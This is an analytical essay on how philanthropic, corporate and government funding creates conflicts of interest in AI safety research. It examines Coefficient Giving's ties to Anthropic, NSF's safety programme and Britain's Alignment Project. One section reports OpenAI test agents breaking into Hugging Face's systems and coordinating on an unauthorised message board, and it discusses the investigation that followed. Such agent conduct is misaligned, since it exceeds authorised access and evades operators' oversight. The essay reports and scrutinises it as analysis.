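In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) counted how many of 267 tenure-track computer science research professors at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto had taken money from large technology companies. They checked the professors' websites and CVs for a grant or award from any of 14 companies at any point in their careers. A broader count also included professors whose graduate study one of the companies had helped pay for, and those who had ever worked for one as an employee, consultant or intern.

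| Professors | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct funding, all | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Direct funding, works on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Direct funding, has published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| Any financial tie, all | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| Any financial tie, works on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
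| Any financial tie, has published on AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't tell whether a company had funded 118 of the 267 professors, so the true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The 52% figure is probably too high, because a professor with several awards has more reason to post a detailed CV than one with none.

Abdalla and Abdalla were most worried about professors who write on AI ethics, since governments ask them how to regulate these companies. But 58% of the ethics group had direct funding from them, the same share as AI professors in general. So the companies may have been funding AI research broadly, without singling out potential critics.

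The 97% figure measures contact with companies more than dependence on them, because a summer internship 15 years ago counts as much as a grant that pays for a laboratory today. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that companies like, and that repeated friendly contact makes a company's view of ethics seem natural, but they don't claim that the companies set out to influence anybody. They point out that Google used much the same reasoning against a critic when it questioned a campaign group's work because Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

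The four universities are among the richest in the field, so the percentages don't apply to academics in general. The figures are also old, and no later count of the same kind seems to exist. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a different kind of dependence that has grown since then. Private laboratories now own the leading models and the data and computing power behind them, so universities struggle to reproduce or challenge results about those models. A philanthropist can replace a company's grant but can't force the company to let a professor study an unreleased model.

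OpenAI was one of the 14 companies on Abdalla and Abdalla's list. A professor whose only outside money came from Open Philanthropy would have counted as having no company funding, even though Open Philanthropy had been an early supporter of OpenAI.

### Money for OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, according to Forbes India. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021. That year Moskovitz invested in a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded. Tuna told Forbes India that both decisions came before it was obvious that the laboratories would make money. Both laboratories presented safety as their main purpose at the time.

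The OpenAI money was a donation, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI, so they don't get richer when it does well. The grant could still have made Open Philanthropy reluctant to criticise a project it had backed, but that motive has probably faded since OpenAI became a commercial company.

The links to Anthropic are closer. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and for about two years he helped run Open Philanthropy while she helped run Anthropic. He now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its main safety policy, according to Transformer. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

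None of this shows that Open Philanthropy favoured Anthropic. The people who worried early about advanced AI were a small group who worked together, lived together and married each other. But a conflict of interest exists whether or not anybody acts on it. Grantmakers who choose which critics of AI companies to fund will find it harder to be impartial about a company where their friends work.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers ties like these. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might be relevant to their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict, for example by telling the people who approve the grant, asking an independent reviewer to look at the grant, or taking the staff member off the case. The policy discourages staff from joining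 the boards of organisations that Coefficient Giving funds or might fund, and bans them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

Those rules are sensible for an employee with a spouse or an old friend at a grantee, but less useful against a bias that most of the staff share. If half the office has friends at Anthropic, an "independent reviewer" from the same office may share the bias. The policy also defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their duties at Coefficient Giving, so it doesn't cover an interest of the whole organisation, such as having more money to give away.

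### What changed when the shares moved

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India put the stake's value at about $500 million that November. Tuna said that any large return would go back into philanthropy, and that the couple wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The transfer prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from spending the profits on themselves, which would reassure a reader who suspected them of promoting AI regulation to get richer. But they had already said they wanted to give away the vast majority of their fortune, so they probably wouldn't have spent much of the profit on themselves. Their main reason to want Anthropic to succeed was always that they could give away more, and the transfer doesn't change that.

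Suppose the stake was still worth $500 million in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the nonprofit has kept all its shares, they would now be worth nearly $2 billion, ignoring any dilution from new shares. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would cost the nonprofit about $200 million, close to the $212 million that Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Someone who cares a great deal about malaria could find that loss harder to ignore than losing their own money.

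Still, the $500 million stake was only about 2% of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India attributed to Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation. The couple could lose the whole stake, even at $2 billion, and still fund AI safety for many years. Judged by size alone, the stake seems too small to explain much about how Open Philanthropy behaved. The fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company Meta also builds AI models, so any Meta shares the couple still own are another tie.

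The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the arrangement. KSL reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times the shares went to a nonprofit but did not identify it. It would help to know who runs the nonprofit, whether it must sell the shares by a certain date, and whether profits from them can pay for AI policy work. A nonprofit that had to sell quickly and give the money to hospitals would be a much better safeguard than one that could hold the shares for decades and fund AI lobbying.

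### Giving future shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient Giving has since adopted a stricter rule for new investments. In October 2026 it said it would normally donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving wants to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". It will hand over the shares immediately, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies.

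This removes more of the conflict than the 2025 transfer did, because the recipient is a named charity that has nothing to do with AI policy, and Coefficient Giving doesn't get the money back to spend on its own programmes. Coefficient Giving could still benefit indirectly if the shares gave the malaria charity enough money that it could stop supporting the charity and spend the savings on AI. But the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so for now it would probably need both the shares and Coefficient Giving's support.

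The rule applies "going forward", and the announcement does not extend it to the existing Anthropic stake. It also applies only "by default", which allows exceptions. Coefficient Giving could have made a stronger case for its independence by treating the existing shares the same way, because its critics worry about Anthropic's interests more than any other company's.

### When the donors work at Anthropic

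Future donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could matter far more than Moskovitz's shares. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the stock market listing price, the pledge is worth $112 billion, about 14 times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, according to KSL. Anthropic also matches employees' share donations, and Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) reports that about half the staff take part. The fund in the title is part of the company, and 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price.

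Much of this money may never reach AI safety. The founders haven't committed it to that cause, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But a small fraction would change the field. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety through Coefficient Giving, that would be $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

Coefficient Giving is well placed to receive donations from people at AI companies. It now advises other major donors for free, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more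 than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

Alexander Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said he didn't think Coefficient Giving had the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did. He added that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues. He has also said he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to dominate the new philanthropy. His answer is fair about current funding, because most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna. It applies less to the next few years, when a grantmaker that hopes to advise Anthropic's newly rich employees will have a reason not to annoy them.

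Donors with ties to AI companies can influence which groups get funded without threatening anyone. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would prefer charities that suit their interests. Groups that want to halt AI development would be the most likely to lose out. Holly Elmore, who runs one of them, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But she has a grievance, and Coefficient Giving could have turned PauseAI US down because it thought protests wouldn't work. An outsider can't tell from a single rejection which explanation is correct.

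A related problem affects outside reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's revised policy recommends such reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviews. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares but gets half its budget from people who do would meet the requirement as written, yet could lose funding if the share price fell.

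METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This rule is easy to apply when an employee gives directly, but harder when the employee gives to a fund that gives to METR, because the fund mixes money from many donors. A strict version would have to cover these indirect donations too, and the fund would have to tell METR where its money came from.

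TNW goes further, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the companies' share prices. This is more a forecast than a description, because Moskovitz and Tuna's money would survive a collapse in Anthropic's shares. But a field that had expanded to spend Anthropic employees' donations would have to shrink if that happened. Safety nonprofits that plan their hiring around these gifts also have an odd incentive, since they will do better if the companies they warn about keep growing.

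### Who investigated OpenAI's rogue agents?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' actions. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so the investigation is a good test of how these ties might bias a particular piece of work.

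According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood and formerly employed Cotra as a grantmaker.

Those facts suggest several possible biases, and they don't all point the same way.

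| Interest | Likely effect on the report |
| --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood want OpenAI to give them access again | Softer on OpenAI |
| Redwood's research matters more if AI agents are hard to control | More alarming about the agents |
| Coefficient Giving's friends and possible donors work at OpenAI's main rival | Harsher on OpenAI |
| Those donors have more to give if investors stay confident in AI | Less alarming about the agents |

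The last two rows largely depend on Anthropic, and they conflict. A report that made OpenAI look careless might help Anthropic win customers, but one that made all advanced agents look dangerous could frighten investors and bring in regulation that would cost Anthropic money too. Greenblatt would also have had to slant his findings to benefit a company several steps removed from his salary. There is no sign that he did, so this is the weakest of the four worries.

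Redwood's interest in alarming results is more plausible. Its researchers have spent years arguing that AI systems might work against the people who run them, and Coefficient Giving funds them because it agrees. They might therefore be quick to see a conspiracy where a more sceptical reader would see software blindly copying a trick that worked. This bias would be just as strong if Moskovitz had never bought shares in Anthropic. But they have also spent years studying how AI systems might deceive their operators, so they probably know best what to look for in the agents' records.

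OpenAI had the most direct influence over the investigation. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI limited the request to events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood gives a slightly longer range, starting on 26 June. Either way, the scope excluded some of the most awkward questions for OpenAI. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from Argentina's National Defence University, quotes the report as excluding earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. Even an honest team with no conflicts of interest would have had to exclude these topics under the same request.

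The investigators did state some safeguards. They took no payment from OpenAI, and they said it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. The statement about redactions is useful because the investigators, unlike readers, had seen the redacted material. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have given it free access to models and usage credits, which can be valuable even without a cash payment.

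Refusing OpenAI's money only partly protects the report against one of the biases in the table, and METR and Redwood still need OpenAI's permission to do this kind of work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on the funding of AI oversight, says METR deliberately sought donors outside the usual network after its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The essay argues that this only moved the problem from funding to access, because companies let METR test their unreleased models voluntarily and could stop. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, similarly objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms for access" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

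That comparison helps show what more philanthropy can and can't fix. A foundation can pay investigators enough that they never need OpenAI's money. But crash investigators can demand records from an unwilling airline, and no grant from Coefficient Giving could have given Greenblatt that power over an AI company.

Most professors with Coefficient Giving grants are further from the companies than Redwood was in this case. A study of how a small, freely available model stores facts has almost no bearing on Anthropic's share price, so the stake and the donors give little reason to doubt it. They give more reason for doubt when a grantee compares Claude with a rival's model, or argues for or against a law that would affect Anthropic. Researchers could look for bias by collecting different groups' safety tests of the same models and checking whether groups with Coefficient Giving's money rate Claude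 more favorably than the others do. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

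## Do government grants carry more credibility?

A professor who wins a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has usually persuaded outside experts that the project is better than most competing proposals. A grant from Open Philanthropy mainly meant that a small staff with a firm view of AI liked the project. Readers who know the difference might trust the government grant more, although nobody appears to have tested whether machine learning faculty do.

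NSF's 2023 and 2024 competition for AI safety research allows an unusually direct comparison of government and philanthropic funding, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for it but NSF picked the winners.

### What an NSF grant tells a reader

NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), describes how the agency reviews applications. A programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten experts outside NSF, after checking them for conflicts of interest. They judge its "intellectual merit" (its potential to advance knowledge) and its "broader impacts" (its potential to benefit society). The officer then makes a recommendation to a more senior official. All applicants, funded or not, receive the reviews without the reviewers' names.

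A movement would find it hard to fund only its friends through government grant review. But reviewers assess a plan before the results exist, so their approval is evidence that the question is worth asking and that the team can probably answer it, and much weaker evidence that the eventual findings are right. Panels can also be conservative, because experts tend to favour the kind of work their field already does.

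Federal grants count in hiring and promotion at American universities. Members of tenure committees know how competitive these grants are, and some have served on the panels that review them. But an NSF grant can fund less research than its size suggests, because the agency set no special limit on overhead in this programme. The smaller grants had a total budget of up to $800,000. If the university charges 50% overhead, that leaves about $533,000 for research, roughly a quarter less than the $727,000 it would leave at Open Philanthropy's 10%.

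The evidence on whether a government's name increases trust is mixed. Physicians had the most confidence in trials labelled as government-funded, but in the experiments with Kellogg's, including a government partner didn't reliably restore the lost trust.

### A federal programme with a philanthropist's money in it

NSF published the call in February 2023, after about a year of negotiation. It planned to spend $20 million, split equally between two annual rounds, on about nine projects a year. A quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and said the agency would "regrant the funds".

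A learning-enabled system is one that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a program that recommends medical treatment. NSF asked for research that would make such systems safe "with high levels of confidence", even in conditions absent from their training. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions it depended on, and give a method for checking it. Applicants for the larger grants, of up to $1.5 million, also had to run experiments on a real system.

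Some of NSF's call is close to Open Philanthropy's own concerns. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is nearly the same worry that Beckstead and Bergal described in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. NSF also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. But applicants didn't have to connect their projects to a catastrophe, and the programme description doesn't mention human extinction, so a professor who thought that scenario was confused could apply without pretending otherwise.

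NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on a standard test. This second rule stops people from relabelling general machine learning as safety research. It still allows some work that might speed up AI, since a better way to understand how a model works could also help someone build a more powerful one.

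### Who chose the projects?

NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the unsigned reviews. They also received information from the grantees' annual and final reports. NSF barred employees of both organizations from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

This arrangement removed most of Open Philanthropy's power over selection but left it some influence over the topic, because the programme was built on what NSF called the partners' "joint goals". Open Philanthropy also learned a lot about who was working on what, and could have used that to approach promising applicants whom NSF turned down, although it is unclear whether it did.

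Open Philanthropy probably did gain some credibility from its partnership with NSF. Its logo appeared on a federal call for proposals, and NSF required grantees to acknowledge both partners in their publications. The sample acknowledgment lists NSF and the grant number first, then Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partial funders. Readers of a paper would therefore see every funder, though a hiring committee might see only "NSF" on a CV.

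NSF controlled the choice of projects, so the researchers earned the credit that comes with an NSF grant. A critic could still call the arrangement a way to launder the philanthropist's money, and that would be fair if NSF had put its name on projects that Open Philanthropy had already chosen. The credit doesn't extend to anything else that Open Philanthropy funded, since no NSF panel reviewed those projects.

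### The topics moved towards robots and control

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000. They divide roughly like this:

| Main subject | Number of projects | Universities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 4 | Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
| General methods for safer learning | 4 | Wisconsin; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
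| Generative AI, such as chatbots | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |

The Harvard project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, is the closest to Open Philanthropy's worries. Its researchers sought mathematical assurances that AI systems will behave as intended. Virginia's project is more typical. Its researchers planned to stress-test the software of self-driving cars in rare but realistic situations, then improve it so that the same failure wouldn't happen again. Although the call invited work on the internal logic of models, none of the 11 summaries mentions such work. Open Philanthropy had put five of its 23 recipients from the 2021 call under interpretability.

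The second round seems to have followed the same pattern. In February 2025, researchers from both rounds met at the University of Pennsylvania with invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes most grantees as having backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable. Cyber-physical systems combine software with machinery, and formal methods are ways to prove that software meets a specification.

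NSF's own rules help explain this. Applicants had to define safety precisely and list their assumptions, which control theorists and formal-methods researchers already do. For example, they can define a drone as safe if it never hits the ceiling. Defining safety for a chatbot is much harder, and the participants acknowledged that strong mathematical guarantees for large language models are difficult to achieve in practice. The call therefore suited people who had worked on safe machines for years, many of whom had little need for effective altruists to persuade them that safety mattered.

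The participants' agenda was wider than the call. One of their four discussion groups covered attacks on AI systems, a topic NSF had excluded in 2023. The participants wanted better ways to measure uncertainty and to monitor and certify AI systems. Although some defined safety as avoiding catastrophic failures, their list of representative research problems doesn't include how to stop an AI system from pursuing its own goals or resisting human control.

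Open Philanthropy might see its $5 million contribution as poor value, because much of the resulting work would have fitted an ordinary programme on safe robots. The contribution could also be a success, because the $20 million programme it helped fund might not have existed without it, or because methods for robots may later apply to more general AI. Nobody has published an evaluation that would decide between these views.

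The movement of topics is good evidence that the money didn't control the programme. The workshop report lists participants from IBM Research and NSF itself, but none from Open Philanthropy. It would be strange to discount Virginia's work on self-driving cars because a funder worried about human extinction paid a quarter of the programme's cost.

The workshop participants also argued that government should pay for this research. They reasoned that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, which makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. The argument is plausible, but the participants were publicly funded academics themselves and could benefit from such funding.

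NSF now lists its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme as archived, but the call only ever had two deadlines, so this doesn't prove that the government lost interest. Still, the planned spending of $10 million a year was about a tenth of 1% of NSF's budget, and a quarter of the $10 million came from outside the agency. If NSF acted only because Open Philanthropy contributed, the programme is also evidence that there was little federal interest.

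### Britain's Alignment Project

Government grants can support research close to what effective-altruist philanthropy funds. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making powerful AI do what people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives two priority questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Open Philanthropy had spent a decade funding work on similar questions.

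UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. Some of the funded projects are by people with strong reputations in other fields. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, according to UK AISI. Such people may have found the subject easier to take up because a government invited them, but the grants of up to £1 million may also have helped.

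The fund grew from an initial £15 million to £27 million by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the partners that joined UK AISI. Canada's AI Safety Institute also takes part through the research organisation CIFAR.

| Type of partner | Names |
| --- | --- |
| Public bodies and research organisations | UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); CIFAR; the Australian industry department's AI Safety Institute |
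| Companies | OpenAI; Microsoft; Amazon Web Services; Anthropic |
| Philanthropic organisations and investors | Schmidt Sciences; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant philanthropist, isn't on the list. A professor with one of these grants can therefore truthfully say that Coefficient Giving didn't pay for it, but can't say the same about AI companies.

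The partners may also have had more say than Open Philanthropy did at NSF. An assessment panel scored the final proposals, but the guidance allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. The guidance doesn't bar Anthropic, a partner from the start, from scoring a proposal to study its own products. It isn't clear whether any company used this right.

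| | Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | NSF programme | Alignment Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the final choice | Open Philanthropy | NSF | UK AISI and its partners |
| Private funders' part in choosing | Full control | Could observe | Could score proposals |
| Required link to AI catastrophe | Yes | No | No, but the project had to help with alignment or control |
| Who could apply | Researchers in universities or companies, or working alone | US universities and nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and companies in many countries |

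OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money didn't influence the selection process and would fund additional projects that reviewers had already approved. The timing supports this, because UK AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and announced OpenAI's contribution three months later.

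OpenAI could still be comfortable with the research it was funding. It thinks companies are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models, and recommends that outsiders explore theoretical and conceptual ideas. The Alignment Project covers subjects such as economic theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Very little of this research could embarrass OpenAI the way a test of its latest model might. But UK AISI chose these subjects before OpenAI joined, so they are weak evidence that the company steered the project.

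The advisory board raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on it, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received one of the first grants. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but they may not judge individual proposals, and Bengio may have had no part in the decision on LawZero. Still, in a field this small, a government seeking expert advice will probably get it from people with ties to the same companies, donors and nonprofits.

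UK AISI's staff also had a lot of influence. They spent about four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and explain how the research would make a difference. That help may have been very useful to an economist new to alignment, but it also gave people who already believe in the problem a chance to shape the project before the final panel saw it. The panel was independent of these staff, which is a sensible safeguard against favouritism but doesn't remove their influence on the proposals.

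### When public money works like a foundation

ARIA, the British agency on the list of partners, has its own AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, with an announced budget of £59 million. Its aim is to put mathematical checks on what a powerful AI system does. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams that work on formal verification, category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and how society could use the results.

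ARIA gives its programme directors much more freedom than NSF officers have. They develop an idea and choose projects to test it, without having to follow a panel's majority view. David Dalrymple, the director who started Safeguarded AI, had been a research fellow in AI safety at Oxford. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the UK's freedom of information law, so outsiders have less power to find out why it rejected a proposal than they do with most British public bodies.

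A grant from ARIA is public money, but, much like a grant from Open Philanthropy, it is evidence that an expert with a particular view thought the project was promising. Relying on such an expert may be the right way to fund an unusual idea that a cautious panel would reject, but it makes "government-funded" a poor guide to how independent the choice was. Ideas also spread between these groups. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* lists a paper by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others on guaranteed safe AI among recent surveys of the subject.

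Public funders also attach conditions to their grants, including national restrictions. NSF supported only organisations in the United States, and CIFAR announced that Canada's contribution of up to $1 million to the Alignment Project was for Canadian research. These conditions can prevent the best team from getting the money, but they don't push researchers towards a particular conclusion.

### Have governments overtaken philanthropists?

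According to one tally of AI safety funding through mid-2026, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If that were true, critics who describe the field as the project of a few effective-altruist donors would be out of date.

The tally's own figures don't support the claim for the whole period. It lists about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments. The government total is larger in 2023, but almost entirely because of one entry, the £100 million ($125 million at the tally's exchange rate) that the UK announced for the taskforce that became UK AISI. The two largest philanthropic funders gave about $88 million that year. Without the UK entry, the main government item would be NSF's $20 million.

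Most of the taskforce's money was for the government's own staff and computing, so it isn't comparable to a grant to a university. About three-quarters of the governments' $339 million is announced budgets like this one, some covering four or five years. The tally generally counts philanthropists' money when they award it. It also treats all of NSF's $20 million and the Alignment Project's £27 million as government money, although Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the NSF money and companies and charities provided some of the Alignment Project's.

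The larger problem is that the tally is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's later figures for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding total $519 million for 2024 and 2025, more than the tally gives for all governments combined over the whole period. Those figures may include work outside the tally's definition of AI safety, but the gap is big. Governments have become important funders since 2023, but they probably still give less than the philanthropists. Nobody knows what share of either total reached academics.

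### Political control

Public funders can also be slow and unreliable. The NSF programme took about a year to negotiate, after which applicants had three months to prepare proposals and could expect to wait up to six more months for a decision. The UK moved faster. In February 2026 it promised a second round that summer, but by August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

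Politicians can intervene more directly. In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that was setting up a federal AI Safety Institute, with concerns about its plans to fund outside research. Press reports identified the likely recipient as RAND, a research organisation that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The committee leaders complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another's work and hadn't revised it in response to expert criticism. They wanted NIST to hold this research to the same scientific standards as any other, and to explain how it would choose whom to fund.

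The letter shows that a public agency's involvement doesn't automatically make a field respectable. Working with organisations close to effective altruism put some of NIST's own credibility at risk. Private foundations rarely face the kind of scrutiny the letter represents. No committee could require Open Philanthropy to hold an open competition before giving money to RAND.

In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its agreement with outside researchers who worked with the AI Safety Institute, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name that February, when ministers also said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. It then launched the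 Alignment Project, so a name change doesn't always mean less money for alignment.

NSF's changes affected many more academics. In April 2025 it began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, especially those for research connected to diversity or misinformation, and within weeks it had ended more than a thousand. In its 2023 safety call, NSF had described broadening participation by underrepresented groups as "central" to its programmes, and reviewers could count such efforts in a project's favour. Professors who included them in their proposals might have put their grants at risk of cancellation.

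The federal government also cut off most of Harvard's research grants that spring, and NSF suspended about 300 grants at UCLA in the summer. Judges later ruled against the government in both cases. Each university had won a grant in the first round of the safety programme, though it isn't clear whether those projects lost money. The disputes weren't about AI safety, but a researcher at either university could have lost a grant because of an argument between the president and the university's administrators.

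Open Philanthropy could also withdraw money, and a professor would have found it harder to challenge that decision in court. But its interests were narrower, so someone studying how language models deceive people had little reason to worry that it would end their grant over university admissions. NSF funding may therefore give a machine learning professor independence from a movement while leaving them more exposed to the government of the day.

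None of this is a reason to distrust results from NSF grants. The cancellations mostly affected which research continued, and there is no sign that NSF asked the grantees in its safety programme to change a finding. The risk for AI safety is that researchers who expect officials to dislike words such as "fairness" may choose other subjects or describe the same work as security.

### Foundations outside effective altruism

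Researchers who want neither effective-altruist nor government money have a few other choices. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in early 2025 and also helped fund the Alignment Project. It supports other causes, including astronomy and climate science, so a grant from it doesn't suggest that a professor has joined a movement.

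Schmidt Sciences isn't independent of AI companies. Eric Schmidt's fortune comes largely from Google, and he invested in the same 2021 Anthropic funding round as Dustin Moskovitz. Schmidt Sciences also arranged for its safety grantees to have access to OpenAI's models and to computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported. These connections could help the researchers do better work, but they also show how hard it is to find a funder in this field with no links to the companies or to effective altruism.

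Older foundations such as MacArthur and Ford have fewer of these links, but they tend to fund other questions about AI. In October 2025 they joined eight other funders in Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme that concentrates on subjects such as democracy, education and work. A professor who studies whether an AI system might resist being switched off would probably have trouble getting money from it. As with NSF, the funders furthest from the movement are often less interested in the questions it considers most important.

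### Are several funders better than one?

The answer depends on whether the funders pay for the same study or for separate ones. The reader in the earlier example starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that some risk is real. If a funder chose a team because its members believed in the risk, an alarm from that team would raise the reader's estimate to 66%. Suppose a second team then studies the same risk and also raises the alarm.

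| The second team | Belief after both alarms |
| --- | --- |
| Also selected for belief, and makes exactly the same mistakes | 66% |
| Also selected for belief, but makes its mistakes independently | 78% |
| An independent team that makes its mistakes independently | 88% |

A second warning about a danger is most informative when it comes from people who would probably have said so if the danger weren't there. If two foundations hire from the same circle and consult the same advisers, a warning from the second may add little to a warning from the first.

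Adding more funders to a single grant adds much less credibility. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen partners, but its projects all went through the same competition, and every partner had already decided that alignment was worth funding. If that competition favoured people who believe the danger is large, having more partners wouldn't correct the bias. A sceptical reader might even trust the research less because of a particular partner, such as OpenAI.

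Having several funders does protect researchers from losing their income if they offend one. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, so the programme could continue on a smaller scale without it. Resolution, which started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, would be in much more trouble if its funder left. The safest arrangement for a professor is probably separate grants from funders who disagree with each other, such as NSF and Coefficient Giving, with each grant large enough to keep the students paid if the other stops.
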